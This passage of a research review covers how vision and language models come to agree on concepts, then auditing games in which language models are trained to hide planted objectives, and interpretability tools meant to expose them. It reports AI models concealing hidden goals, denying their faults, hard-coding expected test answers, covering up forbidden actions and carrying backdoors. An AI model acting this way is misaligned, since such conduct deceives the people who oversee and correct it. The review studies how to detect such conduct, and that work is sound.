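| Sled | husky, wolf | husky, wolf | 1 |

The average is 0.7, only 0.2 above chance. A random list would include any given neighbour 2 times out of 4, so unrelated models would score 0.5.

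Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, where chance is about 0.01. The scores reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. But the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks were more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

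### Chance agreement in larger models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of activations per item. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarities between all pairs of items, and the chance level of CKA grows roughly with the width divided by the number of items. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* items, whatever the width.

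The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models will tend to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their photographs, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

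(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A score of 0.40 becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.20, and zero if τ is 0.45.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The calibrated scores also showed no agreement on the distances between neighbours. More capable models therefore agree more on which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree more on how close those items are or on the layout of the whole space. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

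### Broad categories and fine detail

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 per cent, which is still a broad group. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

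With *k* fixed at 10, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the task was possible at that size. When *k* was kept at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language was stable. The trend with capability also vanished for a million items with *k* = 10 and returned with *k* at 1 per cent. The neighbourhoods that still matched after Gröger and colleagues' calibration are therefore broad categories.

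Vision and language models may agree less than two vision models do because captions leave out details such as pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this with generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of images by similarity, vision and language models then reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences, they reached 83 to 92 per cent. The remaining gap suggests that the two kinds of model also organise the details differently.

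When Koepke and colleagues measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the captions. They measured the correlation between 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the models' agreement with a vision model.

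| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend continues for newer models if the captions describe the images well, even if the captions are short. Agreement was not significantly correlated with scores on a mathematics test, perhaps because photographs contain little that helps with arithmetic.

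With good captions, the overlap rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It exceeded the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which learned together from matching pairs. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so these results also concern broad categories.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a reason why models can agree on which items are neighbours but differ in overall layout. They assume that each item has a few attributes, such as "dog", "fur" and "snow", and that a network represents the item by adding up one direction for each attribute. Items that share many attributes are then close together in every good model, but each model weights the attributes differently, which changes the distances. As evidence, they found that the strengths of sparse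 autoencoder latents often agree better across models than the networks' activations do, even though autoencoders trained on the same network can produce different latents.

### Shared data, labels and designs

Separately trained models may agree more than expected by chance because they have learned the same structure in the world. Human labels are another possible cause, since two classifiers trained on the same labels should group images alike. Labels can't directly explain the results for DINOv2, the vision model in many of these comparisons, because it learned from images without labels or captions.

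Shared data is harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement. People choose what to photograph and write about, and Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement unsurprising given how much internet data overlaps. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. They attribute this to noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. But common words are also the ones for which two models are most likely to have been trained on the same texts, so shared data could also explain the result.

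The 78 vision models included convolutional networks and transformers, and some had learned from synthetic images, so no single design or data set can explain all of their agreement. The comparisons between vision and language, however, used mainly transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to build systems that resemble people and suit available hardware, which could make models more alike for reasons unrelated to the world.

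Even when trained on separate data, two models could agree on the wrong concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the "disjunction problem": if two things tend to occur together, a measure of how representations vary cannot determine which one a representation stands for. Suppose huskies nearly always appear in snow. Two models may give a husky photograph the same neighbours because both represent the dog, or because both represent the snow. Comparing neighbours again on the same photographs would not distinguish these cases, but editing out the snow would.

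### The case against natural abstractions

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that agreement comes almost entirely from similarities between the learners. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a spider could watch lectures on Bulgarian history without forming the concept "Bulgaria". Goals also affect which concepts are useful. In one example, two identical programs can change the colour of each square on a 6-by-6 grid. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it benefits from the concepts "top" and "bottom". The other scores points for a white border and a black centre, so it benefits from "border" and "centre". The essay objects that if the hypothesis applies only to learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form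 identical concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis replies in the comments that only the surroundings need to be similar. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Systems with different goals should also arrive at the same set of abstractions, provided the goals require general abilities and the systems acquire them. Narrower systems, such as the two grid programs, may use different parts of the set. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be false if generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge.

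The hypothesis is testable only if researchers can measure general capability separately. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a missing concept by calling the system too narrow. The trend that Herbst and colleagues found mildly supports the hypothesis, because they used separate tests of capability. However, their language models all had much the same goal, predicting text, so the study did not test convergence across different goals.

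### When simple solutions recover hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* under what conditions a learner must find the variables that generated its data. They write all variables as lists of 1s and −1s. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product, so *a* + *bc* has degree 2. They assume that a network tends to learn solutions with a low total degree, which includes the degree of its internal representation and of the steps from that representation to the answers.

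Suppose the world has two hidden variables, *a* and *b*, each equal to +1 or −1. A network could represent *a* and *b* directly, or it could represent *a* and the product *ab*. The second option preserves the same information, because multiplying *ab* by *a* gives *b*.

| Task | Degree if the network represents *a* and *b* | Degree if it represents *a* and *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| Report *a* | 1 | 1 |
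| Report *b* | 1 | 2 |
| Report *ab* | 2 | 1 |

If the network has only one task, calculating the answer directly from the input is never more complex than building a representation first. With many tasks, sharing a representation can reduce the total complexity. But if every possible task is equally likely, all representations that keep the full information are equally complex on average, as the second and third rows suggest. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is no longer true once tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden variables are even slightly more common than others. With enough tasks, the simplest solution recovers every hidden variable, though their order and signs may change.

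The proof assumes that the input fully determines the hidden variables, that training finds the simplest solution, and that some tasks require the network to output a hidden variable directly. It also partly supports the critics of natural abstractions, because the tasks determine which variables the network recovers. If *ab* were a more common task than *b*, the network would represent *ab*. Othello-GPT, which represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, fits this pattern.

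The result also depends on the architecture, since a network's building blocks determine which functions it can represent simply. Zhang and colleagues prove that with unsuitable blocks, the simplest solution can be a complicated mixture of the hidden variables. Many standard networks use a function called ReLU, which produces straight segments, so they can approximate a curve within the training range but can't continue it correctly beyond that range. In small experiments, the researchers replaced half of these functions with *x* or *x*², and the networks continued curves such as parabolas much more accurately. A similar change to a transformer improved its predictions for thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. Two networks with the same unsuitable building blocks could therefore agree closely while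 both learning the wrong variables.

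## Audits of models with a planted secret

Two language models can agree on a concept for the wrong reasons, so researchers sometimes add a concept to a model themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective or keep a secret, and investigators who don't know the secret try to find it. Researchers can then test methods for reading a model's concepts against a known answer. Tests of sparse autoencoders used planted features for the same purpose, but those were random directions in artificial data, whereas the secret here is part of a working chatbot.

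### One objective behind dozens of habits

Samuel Marks and co-authors introduced auditing games for language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The audited model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even where those scores are mistaken. A reward model is a second network that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers often use one in training.

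*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the secret was planted in two stages. The target first learned from text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator has to find what connects these habits, not just notice one of them, such as the liking for chocolate.

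Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams succeeded. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. When AI agents later attempted the same task, a sparse autoencoder helped them only if its own training data included those documents. It may therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating text, which might not exist in a real audit.

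### Fifty-six models for automated audits

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of models for AI agents to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that show it and others on documents that describe it. To stop the models from confessing, they either trained them on evasive answers or used a stricter method that also penalised confessions. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

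The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. Some of the behaviours are common chatbot faults, so one of the ten guesses may be right by luck. The differences in success rate between tools are therefore more informative than any single rate.

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
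| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. They work because information left out of a model's answers as the assistant may appear in other text it generates. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, they did no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have.

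Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51 per cent for models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and 22 per cent for models trained on conversations with the stricter concealment training. Tools that read or edit activations raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on the easier group, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter concealment training.

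A tool can produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model wrote programs that appeared to work only because they contained the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, latents related to AI governance helped the agent discover a model's scepticism about AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with these latents, 1 of 16 without them, and 14 of 16 with descriptions from an activation oracle.

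### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. They add each activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

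Here |*h*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two vectors. If *h* is (0, 10) and *v* is (3, 4), the formula stretches *v* from length 5 to length 10, which gives (6, 8). Adding this to *h* gives (6, 18). This scaling gives activations from any layer a suitable strength.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. These cover three tasks: answering questions about the target's instructions, judging whether a text has a certain property (such as a positive tone), and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

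Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 models that each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that follow a coded instruction and hide it, the corresponding figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

An oracle could answer many questions well just by reconstructing the target's input text. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave them only a name as input. Oracles for three open models identified details such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. The figure was 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles can therefore recover facts that are not in the input, but they are usually wrong.

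Activation oracles rarely express doubt, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports vague answers as another problem. Because the training needs known answers, it covers only the kinds of information that researchers can already identify.

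### Turning activations into text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which don't need known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a short English text.

The researchers run a text through the target model and record the activation at one token in one layer. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description four or five short passages long. A third copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer that the activation came from and estimates the activation from the description alone. The error is the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate, |*h* − *ĥ*|².

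Both copies learn from this error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, while the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and is trained to make the descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

Suppose an activation of (0.6, 0.8) comes from a text on Korean history. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the description "Korean history", with an error of 0.08. Adding "with a quotation from a royal chronicle" to the description changes the output to (0.7, 0.7) and reduces the error to 0.02. The verbaliser therefore becomes more likely to mention a chronicle, whether or not the text quotes one.

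Low reconstruction error also doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. In early experiments without a preliminary training stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The verbaliser and reconstructor are therefore first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. After this stage they explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and after the main training they explain 60 to 80 per cent. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style.

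### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can score well by identifying an activation without explaining what it does. For example, a description might include two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be false without affecting the score. Only an intervention can test the second claim.

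In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. This noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims, although the full descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share is probably higher, because a similar check detected topics known to be in the activations only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

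Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used false words that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. For example, a verbaliser could write "red" for blue as long as the reconstructor reversed the swap. Similarly, the digit-reading network in the first section could swap 1 and 2 and still get its sums right. A separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the code, made little use of the false words but still used the true ones.

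Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Reconstruction was barely worse when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. But a code made of false statements would survive all of these changes. For example, a false "red" would be translated as "rouge" and still be false. Testing with a separate reconstructor would be more likely to reveal such a code.

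### How informative and how accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative during training, using five settings where they could anticipate what an activation contains, such as traits of the user that the conversation implies. Scores rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

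The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. One included the claim that a text on Korean records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text never mentioned. Claims were true more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

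In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training on other models made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model rewards true statements and penalises false ones. When they did this throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague. They also found that some abilities, such as describing how the target solved a mathematics problem, peaked early and then declined while reconstruction continued to improve.

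These checks cover claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Claims about the model's reasoning matter most in an audit, but they are harder to check.

### The auditing game without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the 52 preferences. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on ordinary data, without the invented documents, and gave both to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, an agent had to show that the audited model represented its preferences as known errors of reward models.

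According to Anthropic, agents without access to the target's training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. The NLA did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. When the agents could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

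The choice of layer may also have made the task easier. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the secret would not know which layer to choose.

The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. Its output might mention the Oxford study because of that training and not because of the activation it was given. This does not make the win rate unfair, since auditors of a real model could also start from a copy. Researchers could test where the words came from by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5.

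### Use on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Nobody had planted a secret in this model, so the researchers had to confirm their findings in other ways.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to that language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

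In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead. A separate method that estimates how features affect the output supported this explanation.

The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether their content matters. The description at the end of a line of verse indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link to the output, but object that the activation could still represent a plan, a tendency to write certain words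 or something else.

The same objection applies to the most important use, detecting when the model represents a situation as a test without saying so. Researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description indicated a test. They flagged 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never said it suspected a test. They also flagged 26 per cent of responses on a set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

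Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower these rates, and steering the model's activations towards or away from awareness of a test raised or lowered them as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that represents only that the prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way. The rates also depend on how many tokens are read. If descriptions wrongly indicated a test at 1 in 1,000 tokens, reading 50 tokens per response would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

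### Concepts that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be easier to find than concepts that form in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of what it represents. In their experiments, the method of planting mattered, and behaviours planted through written descriptions were the easiest to find. The secret about reward models also came from written descriptions, so the target model had already learned English words for it.

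Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on information that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The model therefore represented more about the writers than it could report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same test would reveal little about a more capable model.

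These are still human categories with English names. A verbaliser can only write English, and it starts by imitating Claude's account of what a model might be thinking. If the target uses a concept that people lack, the verbaliser may replace it with the nearest familiar one. The "human simulator" in the vault example at the beginning likewise reports what a person would believe instead of what the predictor represents. The 20 to 40 per cent of the variance that the descriptions don't explain could include such concepts, but it could also be noise.

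Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, may be unable to put the trigger into words even if other methods can detect it. Researchers could test this by planting a rule that has no short English description and checking whether an NLA describes it correctly, replaces it with something familiar or leaves it out.

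### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Anthropic's interest in such tools has grown because models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. In the December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to detect problems by reading what a model writes. The company also needs to explain past incidents, including its models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

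Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
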